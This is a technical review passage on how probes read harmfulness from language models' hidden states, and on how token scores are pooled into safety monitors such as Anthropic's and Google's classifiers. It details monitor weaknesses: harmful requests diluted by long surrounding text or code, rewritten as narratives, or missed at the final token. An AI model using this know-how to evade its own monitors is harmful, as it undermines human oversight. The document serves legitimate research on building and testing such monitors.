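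Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore added a stronger comparison by training classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate, general-purpose model computes to summarise a text's meaning. They tested on rewritten harmful and harmless requests, using 15 chat models that included recent ones from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 families. At t_inst, the end of the request, linear probes did about as well as the sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the model's state at that point contains more usable information about harm than a general summary of the text does.

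Mishra and colleagues also tested whether scores track harm or the coming refusal. For two models A and B, they took only the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. They then measured how well each model's score predicted its own refusals:

Π = AUROC of A's score for A's refusals + AUROC of B's score for B's refusals − 1

A score that depends only on the prompt ranks the prompts identically for both models. B answered every prompt that A refused, so an AUROC of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B, and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's behaviour, the AUROCs might be 0.75 and 0.70, and Π is 0.45. When the score was each model's probability of starting a reply with a typical refusal word, Π was 0.45 to 0.49.

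Scores from t_inst were largely independent of each model's refusals, while scores from the last template token varied with them. This extends the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew between the two positions to more and newer models. However, the test would not detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share, because that would also give a Π near 0.

### Two collection methods, two directions

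A probe's direction also depends on which tokens supply the states. *Harmful Intent* compared two methods on the same prompts, at the same layer, in four chat models. One used the state at t_post-inst, the last template token. The other used max-pooling, which takes the highest value in each dimension across the request's tokens. For example, max-pooling three tokens with the states (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1) gives (2, 3), which is not the state of any of them.

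The two harm directions were about 73° apart on average, which is close to perpendicular. The paper then removed the last-token direction from the recorded vectors and calculated new harm directions from what remained. AUROC changed by at most 0.02 for the pooled vectors but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the last-token vectors.

A two-dimensional example shows why removing one direction leaves the other able to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Suppose the last-token vectors of harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by (1, 0), and the pooled vectors differ by (0.29, 0.96), a direction 73° away. Removing the last-token direction sets the first coordinate to zero. This eliminates the average last-token difference, but the pooled difference becomes (0, 0.96) and keeps 96% of its length. In the four models, the pooled difference kept 89% to 98% of its length.

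Each direction also worked on vectors collected with the other method, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. Both can work despite the large angle between them because a small shift is enough to separate two groups along a direction in which the prompts within each group vary little. Similarly, when Tsatsos applied probes from base models to chat and reasoning models built on them, AUROC on XSTest fell by at most 0.011, even though the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

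These results do not establish that harmfulness has a single location. A high AUROC at the last template token shows that a signal is readable there, and a high AUROC after max-pooling shows that one is readable somewhere in the request, but not where. The two signals might be one assessment that the model stores differently at different positions, or they might have separate sources, such as alarming words in the request and a planned refusal at the template. *Harmful Intent* does not determine which explanation is correct. It removed directions from saved vectors, not from a running model, so the experiment could not show which directions the model uses.

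The text around the request also affects how well probes perform. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) ended the prompt with text that set up a classification task, then trained probes to detect malicious requests. In Llama and Gemma, this suffix improved the probes' ranking of prompts from other datasets. The gain in Gemma was about three AUROC points (on a scale of 100). In Qwen, the suffix was little better than a neutral one. The paper doesn't claim that its probes detect true harmfulness.

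### Latent Guard on unfamiliar text

Zhao and colleagues turned their belief score at t_inst into a detector called Latent Guard. Its centres come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and it flags any request with a positive score. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The table gives Latent Guard's accuracy in percent when it is applied to each of the three models.

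| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless but refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Sorry-Bench, harmful but accepted | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| ToxicChat, safe | 35.3 | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat, unsafe | 72.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| OpenAI moderation set, hate | 81.5 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| The same, with in-domain examples | 83.3 | 91.1 | 91.9 |

On the first two sets, Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 in five of six comparisons. The test prompts were new, but they came from XSTest and Sorry-Bench, which also supplied prompts to the pool of examples for the centres. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which came from other sources, the versions based on Llama 3 and Qwen2 missed most of the unsafe text.

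Zhao and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a small number of harmful examples from the moderation set, such as 50 from its sexual category, to the harmful group. For Qwen2, accuracy on the set's eight categories of harm rose from 20–51% to 83–95%. This suggests that the hidden states contained information that could identify these texts, but the original centres were in the wrong place for classifying them.

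It is less clear that the information was about harm. Many texts in the moderation set are comments rather than instructions, so adding some of them to the harmful group moves its centre towards comments in general. The reported results cover only unsafe texts, so a detector that flagged every comment would score 100% on them. If the same 50 sexual texts produced the gains on hate and violence, the style of the comments would be an even more likely explanation. Testing the revised detector on the set's harmless comments would show whether it responds to harm or to style.

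The version based on Llama 2 did well on the moderation set without extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a more unified representation of harm. But it also wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe ToxicChat prompts, so it may just tend to flag unfamiliar text.

Other teams have since tested Latent Guard. Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier based on word frequencies ranked rewritten requests by harmfulness better than the original version of Latent Guard did in any of 15 models. *Harmful Intent* measured an AUROC of 0.959 for Latent Guard on the paper's own prompts, but with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught only 58% of the harmful ones.

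### Categories of harm

Latent Guard's trouble with new kinds of text leaves it unclear whether there is a general harm signal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. They conclude that the harmfulness direction varies by category while the refusal direction stays mostly the same.

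Part of the 0.6 cosine may come from the way it is calculated. For example, if the average states for violence, fraud and harmless prompts are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), all three are unrelated. Subtracting the harmless average gives (−1, 1, 0) for violence and (−1, 0, 1) for fraud, and the cosine between these is 0.5. So if every category is compared with the same harmless prompts, a cosine of 0.6 may indicate only a little shared harmfulness.

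Steering also suggests that the category directions are not interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2 whether requests involving hate, harassment or violence could cause harm, while subtracting various directions. The model always answered "No" when they subtracted the category's own direction or the one for adult content. It answered "No" in 32% of cases when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning, and in 52% when they subtracted the average of all the categories' directions.

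However, two categories could differ only in topic. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten categories of harm from the state at the last template token of Qwen2.5-7B. They used only harmful prompts, so the classifiers had to identify the kind of harm. The average AUROC was 0.937 at block 22, which they selected on separate validation prompts. It was already 0.903 at block 0, the first layer. With shuffled labels it was 0.497, close to chance, so the classifiers had found a real difference between the categories.

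The block 0 result suggests that the difference is largely one of vocabulary. Only attention can bring information about the request to the last template token, and in the first layer it draws on vectors for individual words that have not yet influenced one another. The token's state is therefore close to a weighted mixture of the prompt's words, which was enough for most of the final performance. Later layers add 0.034, so any deeper understanding of the harm plays a limited role.

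Probes can be less accurate when the vocabulary is less literal. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect posts about self-harm, and on Gemma 3 4B the best AUROC was 0.969 for one dataset but 0.817 for another with more figurative language. The posts the probes missed in the second dataset were mostly figurative, set in legal or news contexts, or full of pop culture references.

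Steering can help separate topic from harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) steered harmless prompts with category residuals, the parts of the category directions that go beyond a general harm direction. Some residuals made the model judge the prompts harmful, while others had little effect and seemed to carry mainly the topic. The ranking of the 11 categories was similar in Gemma, Llama and Qwen (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). In Qwen, the residual for hate and harassment raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases.

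### Controls for a claim about location

Researchers need at least four controls to show that a model represents harmfulness at a particular token, because each control leaves open explanations that the others can test.

| Control | What it can rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts with matched words, phrasing and endings | A response to alarming words or style | Differences in topic or in how harmful a prompt sounds |
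| Training on shuffled labels | A probe flexible enough to fit any labels | Any real difference between the groups, including vocabulary |
| Tests on prompts from new domains, with false alarms reported | A cue peculiar to one collection | A cue that the domains share |
| Changing the state at that token while the model runs | Information that is readable but unused | Damage to other computations, unless random changes of equal size have no such effect |

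Wording is probably the hardest thing to match. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Schwarz in which AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless prompts covered the same topics. Values above 0.95 are common on ordinary collections.

The text-only comparison also needs to be stricter when researchers study location. If a probe reads the state at "neighbour's" in "Tell me how to break into my neighbour's house", the text classifier should see only the words up to and including "neighbour's". The comparison then measures what the model's state adds at that point. Researchers should also collect states in the same way at every position they compare, because switching from one token to pooled tokens can by itself rotate the direction by 73°.

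## Finding a harmful passage by scoring every token

A model computes a hidden state h for every token of a prompt, so a researcher can apply the same probe, with fixed weights w and constant b, to each one and plot the scores as a curve. If the curve for the soup message stayed near 0.1 over the recipe and rose to 0.9 at "break into my neighbour's house", the researcher could locate the burglary clause, which isn't possible from a single score at the end of the message. A full curve also includes the tokens that Zhao and colleagues left out, which were most of the request, because they compared t_inst only with its close neighbours.

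Researchers usually have labels for whole prompts and rarely for single words, so the easiest probe to reuse is one trained on the prompt's final token. That probe may not work properly at other tokens.

### Using a probe away from its training position

A probe trained on final tokens has w and b fitted to the states at that position. States in the middle of a prompt can differ from them for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose that at the final token w · h + b averages −2 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, which gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. If w · h + b is 3 higher for every state in the middle of a prompt, the harmless average there is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The probe would then flag most ordinary words, even though harmful passages would still score higher, at 0.99.

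The weights may also be wrong for other tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* suggests this, since it found a 73° angle between the last-token and pooled directions. Each direction still ranked prompts well on the other kind of vector, but a pooled vector combines many tokens, so ranking pooled vectors well doesn't guarantee accurate scores for individual tokens.

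Probe scores from single tokens are also noisy. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tracked probe scores through the prompts and reasoning of seven models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. When the probe read one token at a time, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. One more word seldom changes the harmfulness of a request that much, so an isolated high score is weak evidence. Pooling each token with the ones before it made the scores stable. However, a pooled score can stay high after a harmful passage ends, so it is less useful for finding where the passage ends.

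### Harmful requests inside longer text

In *Before the Last Token*, an ICML interpretability workshop paper, Doda (2026) tested final-token probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The probe design comes from *SafeSwitch* (2025), a system that uses a model's hidden states to estimate whether the model is about to write something unsafe. Each probe compresses the hidden state at the prompt's final token into 64 numbers and uses them to calculate the probability that the prompt is unsafe. The training data contained only harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones.

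Doda tested the probes on Sorry-Bench requests that were not in their training data, first alone and then inside longer text. The table gives the share of prompts that scored above 0.5.

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests alone | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in longer text | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

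The underlying requests are the same in both conditions, so the drop must come from the surrounding text. The probes also detected at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so they are unlikely to be weak on new datasets in general.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of the missed prompts that Doda examined more closely would probably flag many more harmless prompts too. On Llama, harmless XSTest prompts had an average score of 0.229 at the final token, while those missed prompts averaged 0.174.

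A low score at the final token doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's states at that token group mainly by whether it refuses. Chat models refuse most undisguised harmful requests, so a probe trained on them may have learned to detect the coming refusal. It would then give a low score whenever the model was about to answer, whether or not the model represented the harm. Comparing the scores with the models' replies would help test this explanation, but Doda does not do this.

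### High scores on the request itself

Doda then applied the same probes to the earlier tokens of the prompts they had missed. Doda searched each prompt for the request's original token sequence and left out prompts with no match. For the rest, Doda recorded the highest score on any token of the request.

| Model | Missed prompts | Request located | Average highest score on the request | Average score at the final token |
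|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

Every located request contained at least one token that scored above 0.5, but the prompt's final token scored below 0.5. Doda concludes that the failure depends on position, because the probe responds to the request at the request's own tokens but not at the end of the prompt.

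The search found a match in only 35% to 55% of the missed prompts. It can find an exact match only if the request's tokens appear unchanged in the longer text, so the other prompts may behave differently.

### The missing harmless comparison

These results would show that the probe locates the request if the request scored higher than the rest of the same prompt. But Doda compares the highest of many scores with a single score at the end. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be large. If each token independently had a one-in-five chance of scoring above 0.5, a 20-token request would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of containing at least one such token, regardless of its content.

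Doda's results for whole prompts suggest this is a real problem. When Doda took the highest score over all positions, the probes flagged 100% of both the wrapped harmful requests and the harmless XSTest prompts. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as the average for the located harmful requests, so a score that high doesn't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless question.

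The peaks in XSTest may fall on alarming words such as "kill", which would at least mean that the probe is responding to particular words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of error in probes that monitor conversations about biological and chemical weapons. The probes often relied on a few high-scoring tokens and raised false alarms when harmless discussions used the same technical terms. False alarms persisted even when the training data included plenty of harmless text from the same fields.

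Doda included one control of 100 plain harmful requests per model. The highest score on the request averaged between 0.991 and 1.000, depending on the model and the collection, and the final token averaged between 0.889 and 0.996. So a high peak is not always followed by a low final score, which supports the claim that the surrounding text causes the drop. But these prompts contain only the harmful request, with no harmless passage to compare against.

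No harmless passage served as a control in the wrapped prompts either, so averages like 0.998 on the request and 0.174 at the end could arise in two ways. The scores may be low over the surrounding text and peak at the request, or the probe may give high scores to many tokens in the middle of any prompt because its threshold suits only the final position. The experiment is good evidence that the probe's output depends heavily on position, but it doesn't show that the probe can find the harmful passage.

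To test directly whether the scores locate the harmful request, researchers could compare its highest score with the highest score on a harmless passage of the same length in the same prompt. If the request scored higher in only about half of these comparisons, the scores would give no information about its location. The harmless passages should come before the request, because attention can carry information about the request into the states of later tokens. Researchers could also replace the harmful request with a harmless one, keep the surrounding text, and see whether the peak disappears.

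### Harmless text after the request

Doda's experiment doesn't show whether the final score drops because of the surrounding text's content or because of how much of it follows the request. Mohammad and Bayazıt varied only the amount, adding 10 to 200 harmless tokens to the end of prompts that already contained a harmful request inside longer text. Their method scores the prompt's last token with a harm direction at each layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 fell from 86.3 without extra tokens to 85.0 with 50 and 81.5 with 200.

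They consider this decline modest, but another of their results makes it look larger. Scoring the prompt's first token instead of its last gave an F1 of 80.6. The first token's state contains no information about the words that follow, so this score can't reflect an assessment of the request. It may come from differences in how the prompts begin, or from the mix of prompts in the test. For example, a classifier that flagged every prompt would reach an F1 of 80 if two thirds of them were harmful.

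The last token's advantage over that first-token score shrinks from 5.7 points to 0.9 after 200 harmless tokens. This suggests that the signal at the end of a prompt is partly local and fades as harmless text accumulates, although a shift in the scores relative to the threshold could also lower F1.

### The probe-visible subspace

Doda offers a geometric explanation for the misses at the final token. The probe's first step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 64 rows. If the state changes in a direction perpendicular to all 64 rows, the 64 resulting numbers stay the same, and so does the probe's output. The directions that affect those numbers make up the probe-visible subspace.

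To measure how much of a direction d the probe can respond to, Doda splits off the part of d that lies in this subspace, written Πd, and compares squared lengths:

visible share = |Πd|² / |d|²

If d is (1, 2, 2) and the probe uses only the first coordinate, the visible share is 1/9, or 11%.

The visible share of the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average harmful one was 9.0% in Llama, 12.3% in Mistral and 12.6% in OLMo3. For the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed prompt, it was only 3.5%, 2.4% and 3.2%. The probe is therefore less sensitive to how missed prompts differ from harmless ones.

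As a baseline for these percentages, 64 of the 4,096 dimensions in the models' hidden states would capture about 1.6% of a random direction on average. The probe captures somewhat more than that even of the direction to the missed prompts, and it also misses roughly 90% of the direction it learned from.

It is also unclear how much of the direction to the missed prompts concerns harm. The missed prompts contain long surrounding text and the harmless training prompts do not, so the difference between their averages includes length and style, which a good harmfulness probe should ignore. Comparing the missed prompts with harmless requests inside the same text would remove most of the difference in length and style and leave a direction more closely related to harm.

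Doda tested whether the probe was too narrow by increasing its size from 64 numbers to 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. At the largest size, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. In Mistral it fluctuated between 83.1% and 91.9% and ended close to where it started.

A wider probe can respond to more directions, but training determines which of them it uses. Plain harmful and harmless prompts are already easy to separate, so training on them does little to make the probe learn directions that matter only when a request sits inside longer text. Adding prompts with harmful and harmless requests inside longer text to the training data would address this more directly than widening the probe.

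### A model of the whole sequence

Since a single peak is unreliable, Doda also tried a method that uses the whole sequence of hidden states over the user's text. Its input is the hidden states rather than the probe's scores, so it can use information that the probe ignores.

The method first applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the states vary most. Doda keeps 64 of these directions, so each token becomes a list of 64 numbers, z(t). A hidden Markov model then describes how the lists change from one token to the next. In this model, the sequence switches between a few unobserved modes, each with its own typical range of values, and each switch has an estimated probability. These modes are usually called hidden states, but they are unrelated to the language model's hidden states. Doda fits one two-mode model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless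 ones.

For a new prompt of T tokens, each model gives the probability density of the observed sequence, which measures how well the model fits it. The score is the difference between their logarithms, divided by the number of tokens:

s = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z(1), …, z(T)) − log p_harmless(z(1), …, z(T))]

Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens, and its log density is −800 under the harmful model and −806 under the harmless one. The difference is 6, so s is 6/10 = 0.6, and the sequence fits the harmful model better. Dividing by T, the number of tokens, prevents prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

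| Model | Wrapped harmful requests flagged | Final-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught more of the wrapped requests than the final-token probe did, and it flagged less than half as many XSTest prompts. The states over the user's text therefore contain information that separates these two sets.

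That information may not be about harm, because every wrapped prompt in the test contained a harmful request. A method that responded to the surrounding text would do just as well, and a method could respond to that text even though training included none like it. Suppose, in one dimension, that both models are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for the harmful model and 1 for the harmless one. A value of 3 is unusual under both, but its log density is about 2.7 higher under the harmful model because that model is wider. If the real harmful model were also wider, unfamiliar text of any kind would tend to score as harmful.

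Doda checked whether the score depends on length. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.03 to 0.29 among the wrapped prompts and from 0.30 to 0.48 among the XSTest prompts, so length explains only part of the variation within each set. These correlations don't rule out an effect of the surrounding text, because it appears in all of the wrapped prompts but none of the XSTest prompts. The right control would again be harmless requests wrapped in the same text.

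Doda treats the method as a diagnostic tool and not as a finished detector. It also produces one score per prompt, so it doesn't indicate where the harmful passage is. In principle it could, because the log density of a sequence is a sum with one term per token:

log p(z(1), …, z(T)) = sum over t of log p(z(t) given z(1), …, z(t−1))

Researchers could subtract the harmless model's term from the harmful model's at each token and test the resulting curve against harmless passages in the same way as the probe's scores.

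### Other maps of harm within a prompt

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on states from all tokens instead of only the last. Their probes highlighted phrases about employment scams in a composite prompt. The study used 55 categories of harm, with ten harmful prompts for each, and took the states from the outputs of the attention step in Llama-3.1-8B.

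Their heatmaps can exaggerate how clearly a phrase stands out. For each prompt and layer, they rescale the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so one word always appears in the strongest colour, even in a harmless prompt. For example, raw scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 would become 0, 0.33 and 1.

Shah and colleagues also listed the highest-scoring words across 300 other text snippets. Some fit their category, but many do not. For weapons, "the" scored 0.94 and "terrorism" 0.88. Nine of the top ten words for weapons also appear in the top ten for data theft at another layer, including "Halifax" and "spokesman". This may be because the probes learned from whole-prompt labels, under which every word of a harmful prompt counts as harmful, including "the".

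*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) comes closer to showing that token scores can locate a harmful passage. A small classifier reads the prompt token by token and updates a running score. In the examples with longer text around a harmful request, the score stayed low over the surrounding text and rose when the request began. In the two harmless examples, it stayed near or below the threshold throughout.

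But the classifier uses only the embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small language model without safety training. It can therefore produce a rising curve from the sequence of words alone, without using the model's layers, so a study of a chat model's hidden states needs a text-only comparison as well as a harmless passage from the same prompt.

Several newer monitoring systems also score every token, though they are mainly designed to locate harm in the model's replies. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open models. At each token, the probes score the user's intent and the safety of the reply. The training labels for intent apply at the end of the request, so the probes aren't trained to identify which words in the request are harmful.

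Most of the available word-level labels are also for replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) labels harmful words in replies, working down from the whole reply to sentences and then to words. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) marks the token at which a reply becomes unsafe and gives every later token the same label. In a prompt, that scheme would show where the burglary clause began but not where it ended.

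Islam and Surdeanu (2026) are an exception. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, they created word-level labels for user prompts. They asked GPT-4o-mini why a prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, and had it list the words behind each answer. They kept labels only when the model accepted the correct premise and rejected the false one, and then used the words that appeared in both lists. They trained a small, separate classifier on these labels to mark the unsafe words in a prompt. The classifier doesn't use a chat model's hidden states, but researchers could use the labels to check whether a probe's high scores fall on the right words.

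Such a check would have to account for the fact that a chat model processes text from left to right. Islam and Surdeanu's labels can mark "kill" as unsafe in "How to kill someone?" and safe in "How to kill a computer process?" because the labelling model uses the whole prompt. A chat model's hidden state at "kill" is identical in the two prompts, so no probe could match both labels at that word. A fairer test would score the probe at the end of each labelled phrase, after the words that make it harmful have appeared.

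## Combining token scores in long prompts

An automatic monitor has to reach one decision about the whole prompt, so it needs pooling, a rule that combines the token scores into one. The rule affects whether a short harmful passage can raise the score of a long prompt, and whether an operator can trace a high score back to that passage.

### The pooling rules

Let s(t) be the probe's score at token t, between 0 and 1, in a prompt of T tokens. The two simplest rules are the mean and the maximum:

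mean = (1/T) × [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)]

maximum = the largest of s(1), s(2), …, s(T)

The mean weights every token equally, so it does not show where the high scores were. The maximum identifies the highest-scoring token but discards the other scores.

An exponential moving average, or EMA, is a running score that moves part of the way towards each new token's score. The prompt's score is the highest value the running score reaches:

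r(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × r(t−1), starting from r(0) = 0

A sliding-window mean averages the latest M tokens, which gives a smoother curve. The maximum of rolling means is the highest point on that curve, so it points to a run of M tokens:

m(t) = (1/M) × [s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−M+1)]

maximum of rolling means = the largest m(t)

The remaining two rules use every token but give some more weight than others:

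pooled score = sum over t of a(t) × s(t)

Softmax weighting computes each token's weight from its score, a(t) = e^(s(t)/τ) / sum over u of e^(s(u)/τ). A high temperature τ makes the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean score, while a low temperature brings it close to the maximum. Attention weighting learns a separate vector q for the weights, a(t) = e^(q · h(t)) / sum over u of e^(q · h(u)), so a token can have a high score and little weight.

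Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 adjacent ones score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05. The mean is (20 × 0.95 + 980 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.068. In a second prompt, a single stray token scores 0.95. The table compares the rules on both prompts. For attention weighting, we assume q · h is 5 at the high-scoring tokens and 0 elsewhere.

| Rule | 20 adjacent high tokens | One stray high token | What it points to |
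|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.068 | 0.051 | Nothing |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | One token |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | The last few tokens before the peak |
| Softmax weighting, τ = 1 | 0.093 | 0.052 | Almost nothing, as the weights are nearly equal |
| Softmax weighting, τ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | The highest-scoring tokens |
| Attention weighting | 0.73 | 0.17 | The most heavily weighted tokens |
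| Maximum of rolling means, M = 20 | 0.95 | 0.095 | A run of 20 tokens |

The rolling mean distinguishes the passage from the stray token more clearly than the other rules do, but only because its window is as long as the passage. A 40-token window would reach only 0.50 on the passage. A 10-token window would reach 0.95 at 11 positions inside the passage, so it could detect the passage but not locate its start or end.

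An EMA also makes the passage appear later in the prompt than it is. With α = 0.1, the running score first exceeds 0.5 at the seventh token of the passage and stays above 0.5 for five tokens after the passage ends.

Many published probes pool the raw values w · h + b and convert the result to a probability at the end. This changes these figures but not the basic trade-off. For a linear probe, averaging the raw values gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and scoring the average. Taking the maximum in each dimension of the hidden states is a different operation and can yield a different harm direction.

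### Long prompts dilute the signal

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes as a way for Anthropic to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The probes score only the prompt. They reuse hidden states that the model computes anyway, so they need far less computation than a second model used as a classifier. The researchers trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, using the average hidden state of each prompt.

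The mean-pooled probe performed worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The researchers explain that dangerous content may be a tiny part of a long prompt, so noise from the rest drowns it out. With the same training, switching to an exponential moving average (EMA) with α = 0.5 at test time raised the probe's performance to between that of classifiers using about 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The 0.1% figure for the probe's own compute is only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

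Another of their probes relies on the model to do the pooling. The researchers added text after the prompt asking whether it contained harmful biological information, then read the state at the final token. This did about as well as the EMA, but because the probe reads only one state, it doesn't show an operator which passage to inspect.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested much longer prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, again scoring only the prompt. They used short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations for training, because training on long prompts as well cost 22 times as much. For the long tests, they placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

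| Pooling rule | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| EMA, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of each head's maximum (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and EMA rows are the closest comparison, because both use linear probes trained the same way. Changing the pooling rule almost eliminated the misses but greatly increased the false alarms.

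The mean may fail partly because the researchers chose its threshold using short prompts, but a lower threshold for long prompts would probably not help much. In the invented example, stretching the prompt to 900,000 tokens would leave the mean at 0.05002, compared with 0.05 for a prompt with no high scores. The means of ordinary prompts surely differ by more than that.

Attention weighting can fail for the same reason. With the weights assumed earlier, the 20-token passage gets 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 3% in a 100,000-token one, and the pooled score falls from 0.73 to 0.08. Each harmless token has little weight, but the longer prompt has enough of them to outweigh the passage. The paper describes attention weighting as overtriggering on long prompts, but in its results attention weighting flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the harmful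 ones.

Rules based on a maximum have the opposite problem, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a stray high score. One version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines attention weighting with rolling means:

m(t) = [sum over the window of a(j) × s(j)] / [sum over the window of a(j)]

The prompt's score is the largest m(t), the weighted average of token scores in a ten-token window. The weights are rescaled within each window, so code elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower the average for a high-scoring passage. The probe first passes the hidden states through a small neural network, then applies ten attention heads, each with its own weights and scores. The probe was less reliable on other kinds of prompt. It missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a longer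 narrative, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same prompts, missed 21%. The team's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

### Scoring the prompt and the reply together

Some harmful replies look harmless when read without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that therefore scores whole exchanges. It checks the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the model writes its reply, so it can stop the reply partway through.

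Training a probe to score each token is harder when each label covers an entire exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 100 harmless tokens, and only one of them later becomes harmful. The hidden states over the shared opening are identical, but the labels differ. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe to predict a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

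The researchers address this by changing how much each position contributes to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens to get z(t), then weight the loss at each position:

loss = sum over t of a(t) × error(t), with a(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / sum over u of e^(z(u)/τ)

Here error(t) is the penalty for the prediction at position t, given the exchange's label. With τ = 1, a position in the opening with z = −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a later position with z = 3. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is still penalized heavily. The softmax weights the errors during training and does not pool the scores. After training, an EMA replaces the window because it requires storing only one number.

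On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain harmful information, the smoothing and the weighting each reduced the number of harmful replies the probe missed, and using both reduced it most. The best probe used the states from every layer and missed about 1.4% of the harmful replies, with the threshold set so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

Anthropic then ran the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The system therefore flagged only about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated, so a high probe score was mainly a reason to check an exchange more closely.

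He and colleagues developed a variant to reduce the influence of isolated technical terms, using open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It also scores exchanges. During training, it averages the eight highest 16-token windows:

pooled score = (1/8) × sum of the eight largest z(t)

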